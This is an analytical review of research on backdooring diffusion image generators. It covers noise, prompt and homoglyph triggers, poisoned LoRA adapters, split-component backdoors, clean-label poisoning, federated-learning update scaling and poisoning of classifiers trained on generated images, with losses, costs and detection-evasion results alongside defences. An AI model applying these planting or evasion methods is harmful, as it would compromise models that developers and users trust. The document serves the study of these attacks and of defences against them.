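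At other values of $\lambda$, the sampler removes the wrong amount of noise. With $\lambda$ at 0.3 the fraction is 1.21, so the network predicts about a fifth too much noise. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 the fraction is 0.52, so nearly half of the noise stays in the picture. An attacker could avoid this by training the network to predict $n$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which would give a fraction of 1 at any $\lambda$. This particular loss therefore requires the even mix, but variance triggers in general do not.

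### A check that costs almost nothing

The even mix at which the attack works best also makes the trigger easiest to detect, because it reduces the variance, $2\lambda^2 - 2\lambda + 1$, to its minimum of 0.5.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a device draws that many values of ordinary noise and calculates their variance, the result will differ slightly from 1 by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is

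$$\sqrt{2/3072} \approx 0.026$$

A variance of 0.5 is about 20 standard errors too low, which will never happen by chance in practice. Calculating the variance takes a few thousand multiplications, which even a cheap camera can do easily. On a 256 by 256 picture, the gap is more than 150 standard errors. A device that rejected any variance more than five standard errors from 1 would almost never reject ordinary noise. To pass that test on the small pictures, the attacker would have to keep $\lambda$ below about 0.07 (or above 0.93), far from the value that worked best.

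Li and colleagues measure stealth by the size of the picture that the attacker adds to the noise. The reduced-variance version adds no picture, so they give its trigger a size of zero. But the change to the noise is large when measured more directly. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, each number in the noise typically moves by 0.71, compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. They suggest monitoring noise statistics as a possible defence but did not test it.

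Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) had already built such a monitor in *DisDet*. It sorts the values of the starting noise into a histogram and measures how far this differs from the histogram of ordinary noise. They set the threshold so that more than 99.8% of clean noise passes, and the monitor caught every trigger they took from earlier attacks. It should also catch reduced variance, which makes the histogram visibly narrower, but they published before InvisibleDiffusion and did not test it.

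Sui and colleagues then trained a trigger to evade their own monitor. They penalised any pattern that disturbed the noise's histogram when blended in, and nearly 100% of the resulting starting noises passed the monitor. A histogram records how many values of each size the noise contains but not where they are in the picture, so it can miss a pattern in their arrangement. Such a trigger still repeats from run to run. If it is strong enough, a device could detect it by comparing two starting noises, which should have nothing in common.

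### Smaller triggers and fewer poisoned examples

Learned triggers have since become much fainter. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a generator trained to make small changes to the noise that cause the model to produce a chosen picture. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *UIBDiffusion*, call theirs the first imperceptible backdoor for diffusion models, but they overlook that work. Their trigger is based on a finding from image recognition that one faint pattern can make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph. They trained a small network to produce such patterns, then used VillanDiffusion's method to plant one as the trigger.

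Han and colleagues report a 100% success rate for UIBDiffusion with 5% of the data poisoned, against 56% for VillanDiffusion's stop-sign trigger. *TooBad* retested both attacks at the same poisoning rate and found that VillanDiffusion did better, with 38% against 16% for UIBDiffusion. At 10% poisoning, VillanDiffusion reached 96% and UIBDiffusion 74%. The disagreement is hard to explain because all these tests used CIFAR-10 models and the same method of planting the trigger. *TooBad* presents a rival attack, so its developers had less reason to get the best out of UIBDiffusion, but Han and colleagues also had less reason to get the best out of VillanDiffusion.

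*TooBad* searches for the best trigger before any backdoor training. Some triggers are easier to plant than others, because a clean model that receives them already produces something a little closer to the target. The search starts from a random pattern $\delta$. It runs the clean model on $\varepsilon + \delta$ and compares the half-finished picture with a noisy version of the target at the same step. It then adjusts $\delta$, but not the model's weights, to bring the two closer together. It repeats this 50 times, which takes about five minutes. To keep the trigger faint, *TooBad* caps the values in $\delta$ at 0.15 and sets four fifths of them to zero.

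The search greatly reduces the amount of poisoned data the attack needs. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures poisoned, or about 100, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. It succeeded 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 98% at 5%. VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion had success rates at or near zero at poisoning rates up to 2%. At 5%, *TooBad* needed only three to five epochs, or around ten minutes at the reported speed.

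Like BadDiffusion, though, the attack requires control of the training loss, so someone who can only post pictures online can't carry it out, even at low poisoning rates. An attacker who controls the loss can usually poison as much data as they like, so the practical benefit of a low rate is that the attack is faster and does less damage to ordinary pictures.

Both hidden triggers also evaded defences that use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes a suspect model behave as if triggered. Han and colleagues report that two such defences, Elijah and TERD, failed to find their trigger. *TooBad* reports a 0% detection rate against those two and the newer PureDiffusion. Without *TooBad*'s limit on the size of the values in $\delta$, PureDiffusion detected the backdoor every time.

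A trigger cannot be reliable if it is too faint. Suppose an attacker adds a fixed pattern $\delta$ to ordinary noise. The best way for a model to detect it is to score how strongly the noise resembles $\delta$. For ordinary noise, this score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The trigger raises the score by the length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared values). If that length is small, the scores with and without the trigger overlap, and training cannot separate them.

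*TooBad* states that at most 614 of the trigger's 3,072 values are non-zero and that none exceeds 0.15, so the trigger's length is at most $0.15\sqrt{614} \approx 3.7$. To respond to 98% of triggered starts, a model has to respond to every score above about 1.7, and about 5% of ordinary noise scores that high. One ordinary picture in twenty should therefore be the attacker's hat, and a buyer who generated 100 pictures would almost certainly see one. *TooBad* reports better FIDs than rival attacks, which is hard to reconcile with so many hats, so the trigger in the experiments may have been stronger than the stated limits allow.

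UIBDiffusion faces the same difficulty on CIFAR-10, where Han and colleagues report a trigger length of 1.80. Even if they measured pixels from 0 to 1 and the model uses −1 to 1, the length only doubles to 3.6. By the same measure, the visible triggers of earlier attacks have a length of 6.21, long enough for a model to recognise them with hardly any false alarms.

The limit is looser for larger pictures. On 256 by 256 faces, the UIBDiffusion trigger has a length of 12.74, although it changes no value by more than 0.05. A model could recognise the pattern almost perfectly, because tiny differences add up over nearly 200,000 numbers. A variance check would not find it, because it shifts the total variance by roughly one standard error or less. Unlike the network, which has learned the pattern, the person running the check does not know what to look for.

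### Who controls the starting noise?

To use these triggers, an attacker still has to get them into the noise. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that such attacks have little practical value because attackers can't reach the noise on a victim's machine, and it presents an attack that doesn't require that access. The objection is strong for a text-to-image app on a locked phone.

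One option for the attacker is to alter the software. With DDIM, the reduced-variance trigger would need only one extra multiplication after the app draws its noise. That line of code would look harmless to a reviewer, and the offensive picture would appear nowhere in the app. DDPM is harder because it adds fresh noise at every step. With the usual schedule, ordinary fresh noise would halve the difference in variance within about 35 of the 1,000 steps, so the attacker would probably have to reduce that noise too.

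People who can rewrite an app have easier options than a backdoor, such as displaying the offensive picture directly or replacing the whole model. The backdoor mainly helps them hide. It makes most sense when the attacker controls one small component, such as a library that supplies random numbers, and can't access the code that displays pictures. In that situation, the device should check the noise in software that the library can't change.

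An attacker can also leave the trigger to chance. Aiken and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, that responds to unusual noise that ordinary random draws occasionally produce. Because the attacker can't control when the backdoor acts, the attack would be useless against a chosen person, but it could be enough to embarrass a company or contaminate a large batch of generated pictures.

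Some image programs also let users type in a seed, the number from which the software calculates its noise. An attacker could try seeds until one produced noise resembling the trigger, then recommend that seed online. For a trigger with a length of 3.7, about one seed in 10,000 would match it at full strength, so the search would be quick. An attacker would almost never find a seed that matched a large visible trigger.

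The objection is weakest for models that take a picture as input. An editing or restoration model often starts from the user's photograph with some noise added. If $\bar{\alpha}_t$ at that point is 0.81, the model's starting input contains the photograph at 0.9 of its original strength. The attacker then only needs to influence what is in front of the camera or which file the user opens.

Chou and colleagues tested this with BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10. They damaged 2,048 pictures by adding noise, drawing lines through them or cutting out a box, then had the backdoored model repair them. It repaired ordinary pictures but produced the target when the damaged picture contained a stop sign. They repeated the test for VillanDiffusion with several samplers and got similar results. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the idea to diffusion models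 that clean incoming pictures before another program examines them. In its attack, DIFF2, whoever submits the picture also supplies the trigger.

For a home camera or a medical scanner, placing the trigger in the input image is a much more plausible route than tampering with random numbers. However, the researchers added their stop signs to digital files and did not try a printed pattern in front of a camera. Checking the starting noise would not help the device's owner, because the noise is ordinary and the trigger is in the image.

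## How are text prompts and downloadable add-ons used as triggers?

On a phone, a word is a more practical trigger than marked noise because users type it themselves, so the attacker needs no access to the device. Users can also enter a trigger unintentionally. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often paste prompts from untrusted sources, and that tools for improving prompts can add odd characters or rare strings.

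### Where a prompt backdoor can sit

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) changed only the text encoder and used look-alike letters as triggers. A Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "o" look the same, but a computer treats them as different characters. In one example, a single Cyrillic "o" in a prompt for boats on a lake made the model produce a picture of the singer Rick Astley.

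The attack uses the original encoder $E$, which stays fixed, and a copy $\tilde{E}$, which the attacker trains with this loss:

$$L = d\big(\tilde{E}(w),\,E(w)\big) + \beta\, d\big(\tilde{E}(v_t),\,E(y)\big)$$

Here $w$ is an ordinary prompt, $v_t$ is a prompt containing the trigger, $y$ is the attacker's hidden prompt, $d$ measures the distance between two encodings, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The first term keeps the encodings of ordinary prompts as they were. The second gives a triggered prompt the encoding of $y$, so an unmodified denoiser generates the image that $y$ describes. Struppek and colleagues needed less than two minutes to insert each backdoor.

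Newer models often have several text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a small and a large version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. Chen, Jeong and colleagues found that the number of encoders an attacker must change depends on the target. Swapping one object for another, such as a dog for a cat, took only the large CLIP encoder and worked every time. Imposing a style or changing an action took both CLIP encoders and worked in 99.6% and 76% of tests, respectively. Replacing the whole scene took all three encoders, which raised the success rate from 70% to 98%. Small adapters with under 0.2% as many weights as the encoders' 5.6 billion worked as well as full retraining. An attacker would have only one text encoder to change in a phone model such as DreamLite, but that encoder belongs to a different family from those tested.

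Other attacks change the denoiser. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on the single task of making the word "cat" produce a zebra. BadT2I, an early attack that retrains the whole denoiser, took more than 12 hours and succeeded 43% of the time. EvilEdit, which rewrites only cross-attention weights, took about five seconds and succeeded 82% of the time.

EvilEdit is fast because it solves an equation instead of training. In a cross-attention layer, a grid of weights $W$ converts each encoded word $c$ into information for the picture. The attacker looks for a new grid $W^*$ that minimises

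$$\lVert W^* c_{\text{trigger}} - W c_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W^* - W\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the trigger word produce the output that the target word produced before the edit, and the second keeps the new grid close to the old one. The solution also shifts every other word in proportion to its overlap with the trigger, so "kitten" should change more than "bicycle". This may help explain why EvilEdit raised the FID of ordinary pictures from 19.5 to 45.5 in this comparison. Guo and colleagues' method, REDEditing, also changes related ideas, so that when a zebra replaces a cat, it eats grass instead of fish. REDEditing succeeded 91% of the time, with an FID of 25.3.

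An attacker can also misuse personalisation, which teaches a model a new object from a few photographs. The attacker pairs photographs of one thing with the name of another. In an example from *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), the phrase "beautiful car" produces a Chow Chow dog. Guo and colleagues achieved a 61% success rate with this approach in under three minutes.

### Hiding a backdoor in an adapter

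All of these attacks require the victim to install a tampered encoder or denoiser. An adapter is easier to spread because people download and combine many of them. Users train 868,069 LoRA adapters on the sharing site Civitai each month, according to a case study by the cloud company Runpod cited in *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). People choose adapters by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings. The platforms check the previews but have no tools for finding malicious behaviour in the weights. Adapters on Civitai also come with recommended words that activate their style or character, so an attacker knows some of what users will type.

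Training an adapter on poisoned examples does not work well on its own. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an adapter that drew ordinary cars for "car" and a cat, a dog or a plane for "cool car". The poisoned adapter succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They attribute this to what they call semantic conflict. The encodings of "car" and "cool car" are very close, and an adapter's two small grids of numbers tend to produce broad, smooth changes. A training step that moves "cool car" towards cats therefore moves "car" that way too, and the next ordinary example moves both back.

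Their attack, MasqLoRA, solves the problem by moving the trigger's encoding away from "car" before it reaches the denoiser. It adds this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{con}} = (1-s_p)^2 + (1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the similarity between the encodings of "cool car" and "cat", and $s_n$ is the similarity between those of "cool car" and "car". Both range from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The loss falls as the trigger's encoding moves toward that of "cat" and away from that of "car". The denoiser then receives clearly different inputs for "cool car" and "car" and can learn a different response to each. MasqLoRA also gives poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps, which determine a picture's overall layout.

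Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with the trigger and 5,000 without it for each of the three targets. On average, MasqLoRA succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. Ordinary car pictures matched their prompts almost as well as those from a harmless adapter, scoring 31.4 compared with 32.4.

MasqLoRA's extra weights can't explain most of its higher success rate over the plain poisoned adapter. It had nearly twice as many weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that comparison is not quite fair. But on SDXL it had only 17% more, and the plain adapter still succeeded just 4.9% of the time.

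Backdoors in style adapters were less reliable. With "high-quality" as the added trigger phrase, adapters for six art styles produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures 75% to 88% of the time. Loading four style adapters together lowered the success rate from 81% to 66%, although four object adapters together still reached 92%.

Chen, Li and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonLoRA, to survive this kind of mixing, because an attacker can't know which base model or other adapters a user will choose. They trained the backdoor to withstand changes in the surrounding weights. They report success rates close to 100% on Civitai and a similar Chinese site, LibLib, even after more than five rounds of merging. Neither platform detected the adapters. They also suggest that an attacker could plausibly attract downloads by releasing a poisoned "free version" of a popular paid adapter.

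Phone users may never handle an adapter, because apps such as JuZhou's download finished model files. The more likely victim is a developer who likes an adapter's style, adds its weights to the base model and converts the result for phones. The phone then stores only the combined weights, so nobody can remove the backdoor by deleting the adapter.

### Splitting the backdoor between two parts

Developers often take a text encoder from one source and a denoiser from another. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works only when both parts come from the attacker. The attacker trains the encoder to mark its output when it receives the trigger word, and trains the denoiser to produce the target when it receives that mark. An ordinary encoder should never produce the mark.

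With a Cyrillic "a" as the trigger and Van Gogh's style as the target, the backdoored encoder and denoiser together produced the target style 94% of the time. With a clean encoder, the backdoored denoiser produced it only 5% of the time. The researchers say a backdoored encoder with a clean denoiser behaves the same way, but they give no figures. The trigger also changes the prompt's encoding only slightly, with a similarity of 0.93 between the triggered and clean encodings, compared with 0.26 for *Rickrolling the Artist*.

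Jiang and colleagues say that they put the mark in the first vector of the encoding. This is hard to explain, because CLIP processes text from left to right, so its first vector should be the same for every prompt. The mark may therefore have been somewhere else in their experiments. The idea of a shared signal doesn't depend on the mark's position.

The split makes the attack harder to find but also limits its reach. If 1% of developers used the attacker's encoder and 1% used the denoiser, and they chose each independently, only one in 10,000 would have both. An attacker could improve those odds by recommending the two as a pair. The split hides the backdoor from a platform that tests each upload alone, but is much less effective at hiding it once a developer has assembled the complete phone model, because any test then includes both parts.

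### What an attack costs

Attacks on the denoiser used to need a powerful graphics card (GPU) for many hours. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, reduced this by training only a small part of the denoiser, in the blocks that enlarge the picture's internal representation. They report that the attack needs 30% of the computing resources and 20% of the GPU time of conventional attacks. They measured these costs for one pass through 20,000 examples on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card:

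| Attack | Part trained | Weights trained | GPU memory | Hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | denoiser and text encoder | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 |
| BadT2I | denoiser | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | text encoder | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 |
| BadBlocks | part of the denoiser | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 |

The headline figures fit the comparison with BadT2I, and the 30% refers to memory. BadBlocks uses 80% of the memory and 44% of the time that *Rickrolling the Artist* needs. A full attack takes five passes, or about seven hours at this speed. The attack succeeded more than 99.8% of the time on three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Wu and colleagues say it also works on gaming cards such as the RTX 3060. When they poisoned less than 10% of the examples, the target pictures lost quality.

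Wu and colleagues list 3.2 hours for *Rickrolling the Artist*, but Struppek and colleagues report two minutes, and Guo and colleagues measured just over one. Wu and colleagues probably trained for far longer than the attack needs. BadBlocks is not the fastest way to backdoor a generator, since changing the encoder or the attention weights takes minutes or seconds. But it can make the model reproduce one particular picture, whereas changing the text encoder alone can only substitute a different description.

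Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *STEDiff* that planting a backdoor depends mainly on a few weights and a limited set of denoising steps, so an attacker can skip much of the usual training. They report further reductions of up to 15-fold in time and 82% in GPU memory. Reductions that large would cut BadT2I's 7.5-hour pass to half an hour and its memory use to 3.3 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop with a graphics card could handle. The paper also includes a detector that looks for signs that a backdoor is concentrated in this way.

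The effort required of the defender varies far more. Jiang and colleagues estimate that training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 150,000 GPU hours, more than 20,000 times the seven hours for BadBlocks. But few defenders would retrain a model from scratch. Someone with a tampered copy of a well-known model can download the original to replace it. A unique style adapter or a phone model distilled from a backdoored teacher has no clean original, so the defender has to look for the trigger.

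Searching for a trigger phrase by generating pictures is too slow on a phone. A thousand adjectives and a thousand nouns make a million two-word phrases. At DreamLite's 3.5 seconds per picture, an iPhone 17 Pro would need 40 days to generate one picture for each phrase. A developer with 100 server GPUs, each generating one picture per second, would finish in under three hours. The developer would also need to run the search only once per release, while every phone owner would have to repeat it.

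Lyu and colleagues propose a less demanding check for adapters. The tester measures how similar the base model's encodings of "car" and "cool car" are, then loads the adapter and measures again. A harmless adapter changes the similarity slightly, but MasqLoRA made it drop sharply because the attack's training loss pushes the two phrases apart. The tester needs a clean base model for comparison and has to guess which words to try. The check might also miss attacks such as the one by Jiang and colleagues, which barely changes the encoding.

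### Rare words and common words

The choice of trigger makes little difference to how well a backdoor works once someone enters the trigger. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) compares an ordinary phrase ("beautiful cat"), a marked word ("[v]cat"), a nonsense word ("cfzxc") and a typing error ("cta"). All four worked between 84% and 96% of the time, whether the backdoor was in the attention layers or the text encoder. But the choice largely determines who will set the backdoor off. The triggers below come from the attacks described above and from a list in *Backdoor Sentinel*.

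| Trigger | Attack | Target | Would an ordinary user enter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| an invisible space character | BadT2I | a patch on the picture | only by pasting text |
| a Cyrillic "o" | *Rickrolling the Artist* | a hidden prompt | only by pasting, or with a Cyrillic keyboard |
| "migmnekko" | VillanDiffusion | one fixed picture | almost never |
| "beautiful dog" | EvilEdit | a zebra | occasionally |
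| "cool car" | MasqLoRA | a cat, dog or plane | occasionally |
| "high-quality" with a style name | MasqLoRA | disturbing pictures | often |

Someone typing on an English phone keyboard will not produce a Cyrillic letter by accident. An app could easily block this trigger by rejecting any word that mixes two alphabets. A typing error such as "cta" is more likely on a phone than on a computer, but autocorrect would often remove it.

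A common trigger affects more people but is easier to find. Suppose an app's users make a million pictures a day. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor activates about 1,000 times a day, and a reviewer who tries 500 typical prompts has a 39% chance of activating it. If only one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor activates about once a day and the reviewer's chance is 0.05%. These frequencies are assumptions. The attack studies measure what happens after someone enters the trigger, not how often people enter it.

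If the trigger is a common phrase, users would quickly notice an obvious target, but a subtle one, like the coffee-cup logo described earlier, could go unnoticed for much longer. Jiang and colleagues showed that "electric car" could trigger images of cars with a Tesla logo, and that a prompt for a doctor could produce images of only white men.

Rare triggers suit attackers who plan to use the model themselves. One version of PoisonLoRA hides the ability to make forbidden pictures behind a secret key, and Chen, Li and colleagues report that the rate of accidental triggering is close to zero. Such a backdoor does little direct harm to a phone's owner, but it could let other people make illegal pictures with a model that had passed a safety review.

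Backdoors can also respond to prompts that contain only part of the trigger. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack that binds a marked phrase such as "[V] apple" to a different object. At first, 85% of prompts without the "[V]" mark also produced that object. Adding ordinary pictures of the same category to the training data reduced this to 11%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 94% to 91%. Even an 11% rate is a serious weakness for the attacker, because a tester who generated 20 apple images without the mark would have about a 90% chance of seeing the target object at least once.

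Other backdoors work only when the trigger is spelled exactly. With the personalised backdoor for "beautiful car", the misspelling "beautful car" produced a normal car. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* reports that small changes to the prompt often reduced attack success from 100% to zero, with a small loss of picture quality. A phone could make such changes before every run with almost no computing power. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning instead of its exact words, so a spelling change would be much less likely to stop them.

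## What can poisoned data do to a generator and to models trained on its images?

Most of the attacks described so far require control of training. An attacker who can only post pictures and captions can't choose the loss or decide which pictures the developer keeps. The ordinary loss is still enough to create a prompt backdoor, because the denoiser takes the caption as an input. If captions containing a certain word usually accompany pictures of a certain thing, the denoiser learns to generate that thing for that word, whether or not the pairing makes sense.

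### Captions that don't fit, and captions that do

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes three versions of an attack called BadT2I. One puts a fixed patch on the generated picture, one swaps one object for another, and one adds a style. To swap a dog for a cat, an attacker could caption photographs of cats as dogs and add the trigger to each caption. In the resource comparisons described earlier, the researchers retrained the whole denoiser themselves, so those results don't show how many poisoned image-caption pairs an outsider would have to add to someone else's dataset.

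Mismatched pairs are also easy to filter out. A developer can use CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture and drop the low-scoring pairs, such as a cat captioned as a dog.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a clean-label attack that avoids a mismatch between caption and image. The trigger combines a synonym with an unusual sentence structure. For example, the caption "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy", which still fits the photograph. These details come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes.

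The attacker then alters the photograph slightly. Let $z_s$ be the latent of the original photograph and $z_t$ the latent of a picture of the target, such as a nude woman. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert z_s + \delta - z_t \rVert^2$$

while keeping every value of $\delta$ between −0.10 and 0.10. The image decoder turns $z_s+\delta$ back into a photograph that looks almost the same as before.

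The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,300 ordinary pictures and 50 poisoned ones. To train the model to respond only to the full trigger, they added 300 "cover" examples, which were clean pictures whose captions had either the synonym or the sentence structure but not both. These examples reduced how often the synonym alone set off the backdoor from 80% to 2%, and how often the structure alone did from 87% to 5%.

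Human judges found the target in an average of 97% of triggered outputs across three targets. Content filters flagged none of the poisoned training pictures, and three people who checked 50 poisoned pictures mixed with 150 clean ones didn't catch any.

It is not clear why such a small change to the pictures works. The denoiser's loss is lowest when it reproduces the latents in its training set, and the poisoned latents still decode to pictures of a clothed woman. A model that had learned its examples perfectly would therefore respond to the trigger with ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning for 50 passes through the data may have pushed the model closer to the target than the examples were, but that is a guess. The result needs repeating, especially because the tests covered only one model.

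SilentBadDiffusion, the attack in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024), makes a company's model reproduce a copyrighted work. According to *ME* (2025), which builds on this attack, the attacker could then sue the company for money. *ME* also explains that the attacker doesn't need to take part in the training, only to hide poisoned picture-caption pairs in the dataset.

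OpenAI has let artists submit images for exclusion from training data, but excluding a protected work may not stop a generator from reproducing it, because the poisoned data need not contain the whole work. An attacker can spread its elements over many harmless pictures, with a hat in one and a background in another, and name each element in the caption. A prompt that lists all the names then makes the generator combine the elements in one image.

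The researchers found that stronger models were easier to attack, probably because they learn new phrases from fewer examples and are better at combining several phrases in one picture. If so, a phone model with 0.4 billion weights would be harder to poison directly than the server model used to train it.

### How many pictures does it take?

The table compares the clean-label attack with a data-only version of DIFF2, which targets diffusion models that clean up pictures for a classifier. The last column shows how many pictures each share would be in a dataset of 20 million, the number DreamLite's developers used for generation.

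| Attack | Attacker's examples | Training set | Share | Success rate | Same share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, altered pictures only | 50 | 3,650 | 1.4% | 97% | 270,000 |
| Clean-label, with cover examples | 350 | 3,650 | 9.6% | 97% | 1.9 million |
| DIFF2, data only | 150 | 50,000 | 0.3% | 41.5% | 60,000 |
| DIFF2, data only | 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 74.9% | 200,000 |
| DIFF2, data only | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2% | 79.1% | 400,000 |

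The cover examples greatly increase the amount of data an attacker must supply. Their images are clean, but an outsider would still have to write the captions and get them into the dataset. The attack in *TooBad* worked with 0.2% of the data, but only because the attacker also controlled the loss.

The last column assumes that the share of poisoned examples matters. If their number matters more, a large dataset would be much easier to poison than the table suggests. Both experiments changed the number and the share together, so they don't show which matters more. Repetition matters too, and the clean-label experiment showed the model every poisoned picture 50 times, which a developer with millions of pictures would be unlikely to do.

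Fine-tuning sets are therefore a more realistic target than web-scale datasets. A small company might adapt a public model to its sticker style with a few thousand pictures found online. An attacker could supply 350 of them, or publish the whole collection as a free download.

Poisoned data could also enter through the photographs a user chooses for personalising a model. Personalisation needs only a few pictures, so one poisoned picture could be a fifth of the set. An attacker could send it in a group chat and hope that the user picks it for training. Any damage would normally stay on that user's phone, so this is a plausible way to target one person but is poorly suited to reaching many.

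### When phones train a model together

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends the change in weights, $\Delta_i$, to a server. The server averages the changes from $n$ devices and adds the result to the old model $G$:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

When training averages updates from $n$ devices, a device with poisoned data contributes only $1/n$ of the result. But someone who controls a device can also alter its training software. To add a change $\Delta^*$ to the model, they can send $n\Delta^*$, which averaging reduces to $\Delta^*$.

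*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested this kind of scaling on a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants. Eight attackers were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, compared with 400 when attackers only poisoned their data.

There is much less evidence for diffusion models. *FedDM* (2024) notes that researchers have trained them with federated learning, but mostly on low-resolution pictures. In *DataStealing*, Gan, Miao and Yang (2024) planted backdoors in a federated diffusion model to steal private data. They imagine an employee of an organisation that holds sensitive pictures, such as medical images, and doesn't let staff copy files. The employee trains the local copy of the model to reproduce each private picture from a separate noise trigger. After the server releases the finished model, the employee runs it elsewhere with those triggers and recovers the pictures.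 The attack requires control of the starting noise, which the employee has when running the model.

Each trigger consists of two points chosen from 225 positions, which gives 25,200 combinations. It was hard to plant so many backdoors with poisoned data alone. Multiplying the attacker's update by the number of participants worked when the server simply averaged all updates, and the researchers recovered thousands of pictures. But this made the update unusually large, so a server that rejects updates far from the others could block it.

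Gan and colleagues got around this by changing only the most important weights and adjusting the multiplier after each round. To find out whether the server had accepted an update, they marked one unimportant weight. Suppose that every participant would change this weight by about $u$, and the attacker reports $ku$ instead. The average change is then

$$\frac{(n-1)u + ku}{n} = u\left(1+\frac{k-1}{n}\right)$$

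The attacker divides the weight's change in the new shared model by $u$ to get $f$, then calculates the number of participants, $n = (k-1)/(f-1)$. With $k=11$ and ten participants, the weight changes by $2u$, so $f=2$ and $n=10$. If $f$ is 1, the server has discarded the update, and the attacker lowers the multiplier. The method depends on participants changing the weight by similar amounts, which they may not do if their data differ.

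The experiments used small photographs, celebrity faces and 256 by 256 pictures of bedrooms. The attacker knew the total number of participants. The results show that a federated diffusion model can carry backdoors, but are weaker evidence about a phone maker's system, where thousands of phones might join and leave.

Two related studies are easy to confuse with attacks on federated diffusion models. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) studies GANs, an older type of generator. One malicious participant ruined the generated medical images. As training continued, that participant's copy of the discriminator, the network that judges images, had a large loss on generated images, and the researchers used this in their defence. In *PCDM* (2026), malicious participants train a diffusion model on their own data and use it to make poisoned examples for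 a federated learning system.

### From generated pictures to small classifiers

Poisoned data can also affect devices too small to run a diffusion model. A doorbell camera may need only a small classifier to tell a person from a parcel. Labelled photographs are expensive, so the camera's maker might download a diffusion model, generate a thousand pictures of each class and train the classifier on them. The diffusion model stays on the maker's computer, but a pattern hidden in its pictures can still give the classifier a backdoor. Researchers have tried training models on generated pictures for many purposes, including classifying skin diseases, where a backdoor could cause the kinds of medical harm described earlier.

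Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, added a faint pattern to a diffusion model's training pictures of one class, such as golf balls, and kept the captions accurate. The model then produced the pattern whenever a developer asked for that class, without anyone entering a trigger. A classifier trained on the generated pictures learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a golf ball, so the attacker could add it to any picture and make the classifier label it a golf ball.

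On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated and real pictures, so about 5% of its training pictures had the backdoor pattern. Faint stripes triggered the backdoor 99.6% of the time, slightly more often than when they poisoned the classifier's real training data directly. A more detailed pattern called Narcissus worked only 63% of the time, compared with 99% for direct poisoning, because the generator didn't copy it accurately enough.

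The developer would have little reason to be suspicious, because the classifier scored 94.2% on ordinary photographs when trained with the striped pictures, compared with 93.8% when trained on real pictures alone.

This version uses the ordinary diffusion loss, so in principle an attacker could carry it out by changing only the training data. But the attacker would have to control a large share of one class. When only half of the target class had the stripes, the success rate dropped to 76%.

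Training a large generator from scratch takes hundreds of GPU hours, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which took about one. With simple fine-tuning and a detailed pattern, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time, because compressing pictures into latents blurs fine patterns and the denoiser tends to remove what is left as noise. The researchers designed a pattern that survives blurring and added loss terms to help the model keep it. Another term kept the pattern out of other classes. Without that term, the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time, because a pattern that appears in every class doesn't help a classifier distinguish between them.

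The full method reached 46.5%, or 63.7% with stripes. Even these figures come from tests that favored the attack, because the researchers used stronger patterns for testing than for training. They raised the strength of the blur-resistant pattern from 10 in training to 25 in testing, on a scale of 255.

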